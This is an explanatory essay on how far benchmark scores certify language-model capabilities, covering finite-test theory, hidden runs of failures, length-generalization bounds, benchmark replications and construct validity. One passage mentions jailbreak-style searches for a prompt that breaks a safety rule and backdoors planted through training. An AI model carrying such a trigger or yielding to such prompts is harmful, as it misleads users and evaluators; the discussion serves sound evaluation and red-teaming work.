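Average accuracy over one family is often too crude a measure. A hospital group, for example, might want to know how well a model answers questions at each of its hospitals, because patients and doctors ask about different things at each one. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) provides a theory that covers such cases. They define a task as a distribution over items together with a rule for judging outputs, and a capability as any summary that depends only on how the model's results are distributed on each task in a family. A list of the model's accuracy at every hospital is a capability in this sense, and so is its lowest accuracy at any hospital. Unlike Harding and Sharadin,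 they don't consider whether the model is trying, so a refusal counts as a failure if the scoring rule treats it as one.

Suppose a tester wants to know a model's accuracy to within ε in each of *m* environments, such as hospitals. Testing one environment takes on the order of 1/ε² items, so testing all of them separately takes on the order of *m*/ε². A margin of five points takes up to about 385 items per environment, or up to about 19,250 for 50 environments.

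Wu and colleagues prove that no better method exists if the environments have nothing in common. In their proof, each environment consists of a single question, which the model gets wrong slightly more or slightly less than half the time. An independent coin toss decides which, so results from one environment don't help predict results in another. If the tester asks *n* questions across the *m* environments, at least one environment receives no more than *n*/*m* of them on average, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² questions to detect which way that environment's coin fell. Looking only for the worst environment takes no fewer questions, since any of them could be the worst.

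Testing gets cheaper if the environments overlap, because one answer can then count towards several estimates. The tester draws items from a common pool and weights the results differently for each hospital. If questions about dosage are twice as common at one hospital as in the pool, each of them counts double in that hospital's estimate. This works badly if a hospital mostly gets questions that are rare in the pool, because its estimate then rests on a few items with very large weights. Wu and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity called the χ²-radius, or *V*. It is the mismatch between the pool and the environment that fits it worst, after the tester has chosen the best possible pool. The number of items needed is then, apart from a constant factor, at most

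(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the chance the tester will accept of getting any of the estimates wrong by more than ε. The number of environments now appears only inside a logarithm. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, each environment draws evenly from its own half of the pool, and *V* is at most 1 however many environments there are. With 1,000 such environments and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 20/ε², compared with 1,000/ε² for unrelated ones. If the environments share no items at all, *V* is *m* − 1 and the saving disappears.

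The 200 random pairs are a bad match for the shopkeeper's sums, because the estimate would depend on about two answers, each with a weight of 100. A tester who cared about shopkeepers would need many more small numbers in the pool.

To calculate the weights, the tester must know how common each item is in each environment. Wu and colleagues assume the tester knows this, which is a large assumption for a general-purpose chatbot. They leave the case where the tester doesn't know it for later work.

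### Can testing show that a model is never wrong?

An average allows for some errors, but people often take "it can add" to mean that the system follows a rule without exceptions, as they would for a pocket calculator.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could be convinced that a circuit in his university's computer, which multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, was correct. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its owners wanted every one to be right because they couldn't know which ones they would need. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never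 to ...". He proposed examining how the mechanism works and proving from its structure that it is correct.

Dijkstra's remark isn't literally true. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input proves a program correct if the set of inputs is small enough. The remark also leaves out what sampling can show. Three hundred random multiplications without an error would have been good evidence that the circuit failed on fewer than 1% of all pairs, though a multiplier should be more reliable than that.

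#### A hidden run of failures

Wu and colleagues give a more exact version of Dijkstra's argument. The inputs are strings of *n* bits, so there are 2ⁿ of them. The tester wants to estimate, to within *M*, how many inputs the model gets wrong.

Imagine that a coin toss decides which of two models the tester receives. One is always right. The other fails on a single unbroken run of 2*M* + 1 inputs, which starts at a random place, and is right everywhere else. The tester may ask *T* questions. The chance that any of them lands in the hidden run is at most about

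*T* × (2*M* + 1) / 2ⁿ.

If *T* is small enough to keep this at or below 1/4, the flawed model will answer every test correctly at least three-quarters of the time. The tester therefore can't tell from a perfect record which model they have, but must still give an estimate. If the estimate is *M* or less, it is too low by more than *M* whenever the model is flawed. This happens with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is more than *M*, it is too high by more than *M* whenever the model is perfect, which happens half the time. Either way, the tester fails more than a third of the time.

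Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a series of right answers doesn't show where to look next. The tester also can't dismiss the flawed model as too complicated to exist. To produce the failures, the model only has to check whether the input is between two numbers, which a small circuit can do.

There are about 1.07 billion possible 30-bit inputs. If the tester tolerates an error of 1,000 failing inputs, the hidden run contains 2,001 inputs, and 2²⁸/2,001 ≈ 134,150 questions are not enough. By the same argument, up to about 12,500 questions are not enough for the 100 million sums in the addition test. The hidden failures could be all the sums of 4,321 and a number from 3,000 to 5,000. A random test of 200 items would include one of those sums about 0.4% of the time.

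If a model answers 134,150 random questions correctly, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 22 in a million, or fewer than about 24,000 failing inputs in the family of 1.07 billion. To lower that limit to 1,000, the tester would need about 3.2 million random questions without an error, which is still only 0.3% of the family.

The problem gets much worse when inputs are longer or the tester tolerates no failures. With 60-bit inputs and the same tolerance of 1,000 failures, about 144 trillion questions aren't enough. Sixty bits is less than a computer normally uses to store an eight-letter word. If the tester tolerates no failures, even 268 million questions aren't enough for 30-bit inputs, although they would cover a quarter of all cases.

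#### When 20 questions are enough

The hidden-run argument depends on the tester knowing very little about the kind of model being tested. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the tester knows more.

A parity function looks at certain positions in a string of bits and outputs whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. Suppose a tester knows that a model computes some parity function on 30 bits, and wants to check that it looks at the right positions. If it looks at the wrong ones, there is at least one position that it counts but should ignore, or ignores but should count. Flipping the bit in that position changes either the model's answer or the correct answer, but not both, so the model is right on one of the two inputs and wrong on the other. All the inputs can be paired this way, so the model is wrong on exactly half of them.

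A single random question therefore has a 50% chance of exposing a faulty parity function. The chance that 20 questions all miss the fault is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The tester needs so few questions because a faulty parity function can't be wrong on just a few inputs.

But the tester has to learn from some other source that the model computes a parity function, because a model that computed the right parity everywhere except on a hidden run of 2,001 inputs would almost certainly pass the same 20 questions.

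### What structure do language models offer?

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers in which each token's representation draws on other tokens. This structure may rule out some of the isolated failures that an arbitrary circuit could have. Theorists have looked for such guarantees mainly by asking whether a transformer that handles short inputs correctly must also handle long ones.

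*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a result about fixed-precision transformers, which store every number with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. If two such transformers give the same outputs on every input up to a certain length *C*, they give the same outputs on inputs of any length. So if one of them does a task perfectly and the other is the model being tested, a match on every input up to length *C* proves that the model is correct on inputs of every length.

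The proof treats the comparison between the two transformers as a machine that moves from state to state as it reads the input. Henry and colleagues show that the machine can never return to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times. If any input makes the transformers disagree, then some input no longer than that limit does too.

But *C* is enormous. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it and use whichever is smaller. One grows exponentially with the width of the model's attention heads (the parts that compare tokens with each other), and the other grows exponentially with the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. For a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, both give lengths too long to test. Their transformers also lack the usual way of marking each token's position.

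Better mathematics won't much reduce the length of test inputs needed in the worst case. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing fixed-precision transformers sometimes requires inputs of exponential length. For idealised transformers whose attention becomes more precise as inputs get longer, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, even when there are only two layers. The paper shows that such a transformer can encode an equation so that it accepts some input only if the equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved long ago that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every equation it is given.

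Guarantees about averages are easier to get. Henry and colleagues show that if a fixed-precision transformer errs on at most a share ε of random strings up to a sufficient length, it errs on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. The sufficient length still depends on *C*, and random strings don't resemble what people type. Still, their analysis suggests that some behaviour doesn't appear at all in short inputs, so a few long test items may reveal more than many short ones. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, likewise found that success carries over to longer inputs when shorter ones already make the model do the same kind of internal computation.

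Experiments show that real models do have some structure. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, gave Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes every multiplication up to 99 × 99. The smallest model did better on multiplications that were common in web text (a correlation of 0.27), but for the two largest models the correlation was only about 0.04. The larger models' errors also looked like slips in long multiplication. For example, one model gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986. Sato concludes that as models get bigger, they increasingly calculate answers instead of remembering them. If that is right, a tester can look for errors where the calculation is hard, much as software testers try inputs at the boundaries between classes. These results are a reason to expect that a large model's errors won't be scattered arbitrarily, but they are far from a proof.

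### "Usually right" and "never wrong"

Sato proposes measuring a model's zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which it solves every problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, had a horizon of 126 for multiplication without tools. It got all 15,876 products of two numbers from 1 to 126 right, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. If that were its only error among the products up to 127 × 127, a test of 300 of them chosen at random would miss it more than 98% of the time.

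Models can have the same accuracy and different horizons. The two largest Qwen2.5 models both scored 98.6% on multiplications up to 99 × 99, but one had a horizon of 33 and the other of 42. Accuracy is more useful to someone who can tolerate an occasional mistake, and the horizon to someone who wants to know where mistakes begin. However, a single mistake on a small problem can lower the horizon. It also depends on the prompt, and when Sato tried five wordings with another of the models, its horizon ranged from 26 to 43. So even if a model gets every possible case right, the proof holds only for the prompt used, with the randomness in the model's choice of words switched off.

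Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how errors are distributed. NIST found that a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A user who gets a wrong answer about a table is therefore less likely to get a right one by asking again. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment that Princeton researchers sent to NIST in 2026, uses more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to argue that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy.

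For many purposes, a model only needs to be usually right. If a company's customers ask the kinds of questions that the tester sampled, and one wrong answer does little harm, the company needs only an interval around the model's average score. The theorem about hidden failures is no reason to distrust that interval, because people don't normally arrange a model's errors so that testers will miss them.

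The hidden run is a more realistic worry when somebody has a reason to search for failures or create them. Someone who wants a model to break a safety rule needs to find only one prompt that works and can then reuse it, so a failure that affects one ordinary prompt in a million may affect every prompt this person sends. Somebody with access to the training could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Wu and colleagues compare their result to earlier work on the limits of detecting backdoors.

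Testers can also respond by searching for failures. Kaur calculates that a good search provides far more evidence than a large random sample. Suppose a team of testers would provoke harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If random prompts produce harm 0.1% of the time in the unsafe model and 0.05% in the safe one, one failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to random prompts. These success rates are illustrative, and real testers rarely know their own. A team learns nothing from another success if it breaks every model it tries, and little from another failure if it has never broken one.

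Another approach is to check the model's answers instead of trying to certify the model. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026), in *Certificates in AI*, describe systems that produce, with each result, a certificate that can be verified without trusting the system. This approach suits the puzzles in the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking", because a short program can check a list of moves. A hidden run of failures then matters little, because the program will reject any wrong list, although the user still won't have a solution. Checking a summary of a long report or a piece of medical advice is much harder, because no short program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

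## Do high scores hold up when the test items change?

Most answers are harder to check than a list of puzzle moves, so people who use a model usually have to rely on its test scores. Researchers can find out how much those scores depend on the particular test items by changing the items and running the test again. They could do this with the addition test, on which the model got 188 of 200 sums right.

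The tester could draw 200 new sums from the same range. If the score fell by more than chance would explain, either the new sums were harder or the model had some advantage on the old ones, such as having been trained on them.

A tester could change details that don't affect the sum, for example by turning each addition problem into a story about apples. A drop in the score would suggest that the model relied on the usual wording or had trouble finding the sum in the story.

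A more drastic change is to alter the rules. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 58 + 26 equals 85 instead of 84. A model that failed in base 9 might still add perfectly in base 10, but its skill would be narrower than that of someone who understands why carrying works and can adjust.

### New items of the same type

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models have to sort into 1,000 categories. By 2019 researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models to do well on the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 images to see whether the scores would hold up. They collected photos from Flickr, as the original researchers had, and from a similar period. They then paid online workers to pick out the photos that showed a given object, and modelled the workers'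 instructions on the original ones.

All the models did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that made ImageNet famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point, so chance can't explain the drop.

If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came at the end of the longest series of adjustments. In fact the better models tended to lose slightly less. Across all the models, the relation was roughly

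new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

For each image, the researchers knew the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object. When they filled a test with the images that workers chose most often, the models scored about two points higher than on the original ImageNet. When they instead matched the selection frequencies of the original images as closely as they could, the models scored about 12 points lower than on the original. Every image in both tests was correctly labeled, so a seemingly minor decision about how to choose photos changed the average score by about 14 points.

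The new images were harder than the originals even though the two sets had been matched on selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this difference to a statistical bias. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's frequency from a small number of workers, sometimes only ten. If most photos on Flickr are poor examples of their category, an image that seven of ten workers accepted is more likely to be a poor example with an overestimated frequency than a good one with an underestimated frequency. Matching on these noisy estimates therefore makes the new test's images worse on average. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

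Contamination is a further worry with language models. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a popular set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, including 1,319 for testing. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private, as described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for a given number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's.

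Zhang and colleagues did more than most to show that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones.

Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the old test problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. This link accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the models' ranks.

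The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at mathematics to do well without having seen the problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for only one model. Even models that had memorised some material could solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new set.

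All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best already scored above 95% on GSM8K. The experiment is now useful mainly for showing that contamination can inflate a score by several points without accounting for the whole score.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. The researchers tested 25 models on these versions, from small open models to OpenAI's o1-preview.

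Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues find this alarming because all the versions need the same reasoning. However, if a model gets 80% of such questions right and errs at random, its score will vary by about four points from one set of 100 to the next, and the best of 50 sets will typically beat the worst by about 18 points. The spread shows that these models made mistakes on problems they could sometimes solve, but ordinary slips would produce much the same spread.

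The average scores are more informative. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on most of the new versions. Contamination could explain this, but every model took the same 100 questions, so slightly easier numbers in the originals could too. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues chose new numbers from similar ranges and checked that the models' arithmetic remained accurate across them. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's strongest general model.

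Some of the other changes went beyond surface details and added clauses to the problem. One problem gives the price of a phone call as $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, and asks for the cost of an hour. The answer is $31. In a longer version, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the answer is $24. A further version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the answer to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause. The longer problems need more steps, so occasional slips could explain some of the decline, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, but they admit that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

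The largest drops came from adding a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, the worst-affected model, and considerably even for o1-preview.

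School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a solver might subtract the five kiwis thinking the writer wanted it. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to say how unusual this mistake is. But Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight worked examples in the prompt, all of which correctly ignored an irrelevant detail. These should have cleared up any misunderstanding about what the writer wanted, but they didn't help Llama-3-8B or Phi-3, the two models for which the results are described. That is good evidence of a real weakness in those two models, which are both small and now old, but weaker support for the paper's general conclusion that language models match patterns and can't reason formally.

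### New rules

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed, such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. The models usually did worse on these than on the ordinary versions. Researchers soon applied the same idea in a dispute about analogies.

If abcd changes to abce, how should ijkl change? Most people answer ijkm. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these letter-string problems, and took this as a sign that an ability to reason by analogy was emerging. But *m* follows *l* in so much text on the web that a model might solve such problems by continuing familiar sequences, without grasping the relation between the two strings.

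Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet used in analogy problems. In one example, *b* and *u* trade places, so *b* comes after *t*. Moving the last letter of rst forward one place then gives rsb instead of rsu. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets out of symbols. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and recruited 263 people who each solved 14.

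On simple problems, people did well with both the normal and the altered alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as soon as the alphabet changed. The contrast was smaller on harder problems, which also reversed the letters or inserted distracting ones, because people and models did badly with both kinds of alphabet. To check that the models could follow the instructions, Lewis and Mitchell borrowed a test from Wu's study, asking which letter came next or before in the altered alphabet. The models generally answered correctly, so they could usually identify the new order but often failed to apply it in an analogy.

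Lewis and Mitchell had the models answer without writing out any reasoning, because Webb and colleagues had made their claim under that condition. The result therefore covers only what the models could do without elicitation. Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that models did better on altered alphabets when they could run code for steps such as counting along the alphabet. In their view, the models had recognized the analogy but miscounted.

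*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) gave a similar test to much more recent models. It scrambled the order of all 26 letters and gave each model 600 problems with neighbouring letters and 600 with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
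| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, made almost no mistakes. GPT-4's results are therefore no longer evidence that language models in general can't cope with an unfamiliar alphabet. People in an earlier study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on the problems in the right-hand column, and only GLM-5.3 did worse. The human figure is only a rough guide, because scores on such problems depend on who takes part. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, for example, did better on the simplest original problems than Webb's students.

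Some models did much worse on certain problems than their averages suggest. When the task was to repair one wrong letter in a sequence whose letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right and Kimi-K3 only 48%. Reasoning effort also affected scores. GPT-5.4 got 89.3% of the problems with neighbouring letters right at low effort, ten percentage points lower than at high effort.

Long and colleagues did not test the models on the normal alphabet, so their results can't show how much the change of rules lowered any model's score. They also used only one scrambled alphabet, from a benchmark that Webb and colleagues introduced in 2025. If models have since trained on text that contains it, the alphabet is no longer unfamiliar to them. A tester could easily check for this by scrambling the letters again.

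### What caused the drop?

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Mitchell urges AI researchers to use control experiments like those that exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A lower score on changed items can have several causes, and each requires a different control.

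A tester can check for contamination by comparing models that may have seen the old items with models that can't have. If only the models that may have seen them lose accuracy on fresh items, contamination is the likely cause. If every model loses about the same amount, the new items are probably harder. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between old and new problems for GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data came from before GSM8K. But both models are poor at mathematics, so this check was unlikely to reveal a small difference in difficulty. The timed test with people is better evidence of whether the two sets are equally hard.

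A model may also piece together an answer from thousands of similar items in its training data, without having seen the test item itself. Mitchell, following Subbarao Kambhampati, calls this approximate retrieval. Testing with new items of the same type can't detect it, because they resemble the training data as closely as the old ones do. Phi-2's success on new school problems therefore rules out simple memorisation but not approximate retrieval. Testers need items that require the same reasoning but are rare in the training data, and the altered alphabets are meant to provide them. Testers can also check whether accuracy rises with how often an item appears in web text, as Sato did for multiplications.

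Approximate retrieval is not necessarily a defect. People also solve word problems by remembering similar ones, and a user whose questions are all of a common type may never notice that the model relies on it. It matters when someone claims the model will cope with unusual questions.

If the tester suspects a shortcut, the best control is a set of items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer or can't work. Lewis and Mitchell used a similar control with digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with a missing entry to fill in. When they moved the missing entry from its usual place in the bottom right corner to a random one, people did as well as before and the GPT models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols changed little for either people or models. This suggests that the models depended on the usual position of the gap but not on familiar symbols. In another test, the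 models had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third, and their choices depended heavily on the order of the options, while people's didn't. Giving each item in both orders controls for this.

Scores may drop simply because the new items are harder, which is easy to overlook. Testers can check for this by giving both sets to people, as Zhang and colleagues did, but items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for machines. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, and models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new version. In a first check, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones. That result doesn't settle whether the models had a real weakness or the images merely differed in some way that people don't notice. Comparisons with people are also less informative when a test changes the rules, because an adult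 who has used the normal alphabet for decades is at a disadvantage with a new one too.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are badly broken but have also driven much of the field's progress. In defence of benchmarks, he and his colleagues argue that one can be useful even if its percentages mean little, because a researcher choosing between two methods only needs it to rank them correctly.

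Models tested on ImageNet scored more than ten points lower on new images, but almost all of them kept their rank. Researchers would therefore have made nearly all the same decisions using the new test. Other research found that image models' rankings also carried over to different image datasets.

Rankings of language models hold up less well, often differing between benchmarks meant to test the same skill. Hardt and his colleagues blame unequal preparation. Researchers in the ImageNet competition mostly trained their models on the same images, whereas each developer of a language model assembles its own training data and often keeps it secret. Some include many exercises that look like the benchmarks. Hardt's group calls this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it involves no test items, and the group doesn't consider it cheating. It gives a model an advantage like that of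 students who have practised with past exam papers over students who know the subject equally well but have never seen the format.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured this advantage in 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such training in their reports. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

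The researchers also produced the lead artificially. When they gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models pulled ahead by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When all the models got the extra training, the difference again nearly disappeared.

A further experiment helps separate this effect from contamination. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag, researchers usually check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped with both methods, so it is more likely that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice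 questions in general.

The practical proposal is therefore to train models before testing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training each model on practice items for each benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed, on average, on the order of about 76% of model pairs before this training and about 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

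The shared training seems to have produced this agreement by revealing differences that already existed between the models, not by making the models more alike. To test this, the researchers measured how well each model could predict text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For models without any chatbot training, the ranking on this measure before the shared training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). For models with chatbot training, the agreement was much weaker (τ = 0.51), which the researchers attributed to chatbot training making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

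Many newer benchmarks come without practice items, and some companies don't let outsiders train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the first problem with a method that needs no separate training data. It prepares the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts to rewards for its outputs. This brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together, but the method still requires access to the models.

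### What a stable ranking leaves open

Models can keep the same ranking when the test items change, even if some scores fall sharply. In Long and colleagues' test, the five models came out in the same order on both sets of problems, but GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the letters were further apart, while Qwen3.8-27B lost almost none. That drop matters to someone already using GLM-5.3, even if it wouldn't affect a choice of the best of the five.

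Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't show that they measure the right thing. Suppose several models add by looking only one column ahead for a carry, the shortcut described in *The Lookahead Limitation*, and some apply it more accurately than others. Tests with random pairs of numbers would all rank these models in the same order without showing that every model fails on long chains of carries. Most of the 24 benchmarks in the study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt consist of multiple-choice questions, so general skill at choosing between options could account for part of the agreement.

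Some pairs of models are also much easier to rank than others. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest will outscore the smallest on almost any test. Buyers usually choose between close competitors, and the 12% of pairs that benchmarks still rank differently probably include many of those. The experiment didn't include anything like today's leading models, which are far larger.

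Rankings are least reliable when developers try to rank high on a particular leaderboard. In the GSM1k experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested little-known models near the top of a popular leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. ImageNet researchers tuned their models to one test for years without making its rankings unreliable, but they couldn't add whatever they liked to the training data.

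Equal preparation also changes what the score measures. A company that plans to train a model further wants to know which one will be best afterwards, and Hardt's group has good evidence that training before testing helps predict this. But a chatbot user gets the model as it is. If the developer prepared it well for answering questions, the user benefits, and it would be odd to remove that benefit from the score as if it were an error. Hardt and his colleagues accept this and recommend testing models both with and without the extra training.

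## Do scores on separate skills add up to general ability?

A score on a reasoning benchmark is evidence about reasoning only if the benchmark measures reasoning, however the developer prepared the model. Psychologists have the same problem with traits they can't observe directly, such as extraversion. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it was designed to measure. To support a claim about general ability, success on the separate skills in a test must also reflect something that would help with tasks outside the test.

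### The parts of construct validity

Content validity is how fully a test's items cover the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students sit AIME without a calculator, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

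Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with tests of other skills than with tests of the same skill. If MATH scores correlated with history trivia scores as strongly as with FrontierMath scores, there would be no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Real benchmarks come close to this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics,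 and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with an outcome that matters outside the test. For a coding benchmark, the outcome might be the share of a model's code that a company's programmers accept.

### Raji and colleagues' museum

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. One room holds things you find on a wall, and another holds carrots. At the end, Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

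According to Raji and colleagues, shared benchmarks spread in the 1980s through work on speech recognition and machine translation, where the test resembled the job that researchers wanted done. Later researchers began to treat benchmarks such as ImageNet, or the language collection GLUE, as measures of "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't represent a general ability because its data, however large the collection, is finite and was chosen at a certain time for a certain purpose. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful and object only to presenting them as general.

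A random sample of 200 sums supports a fairly precise claim about all 100 million, so a test's finite size doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. The argument is stronger when it is about how people choose the test items, because nobody can list every case of language understanding and sample from that list.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark authors deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then read them and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, the experts answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its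 authors' claims.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |
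| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

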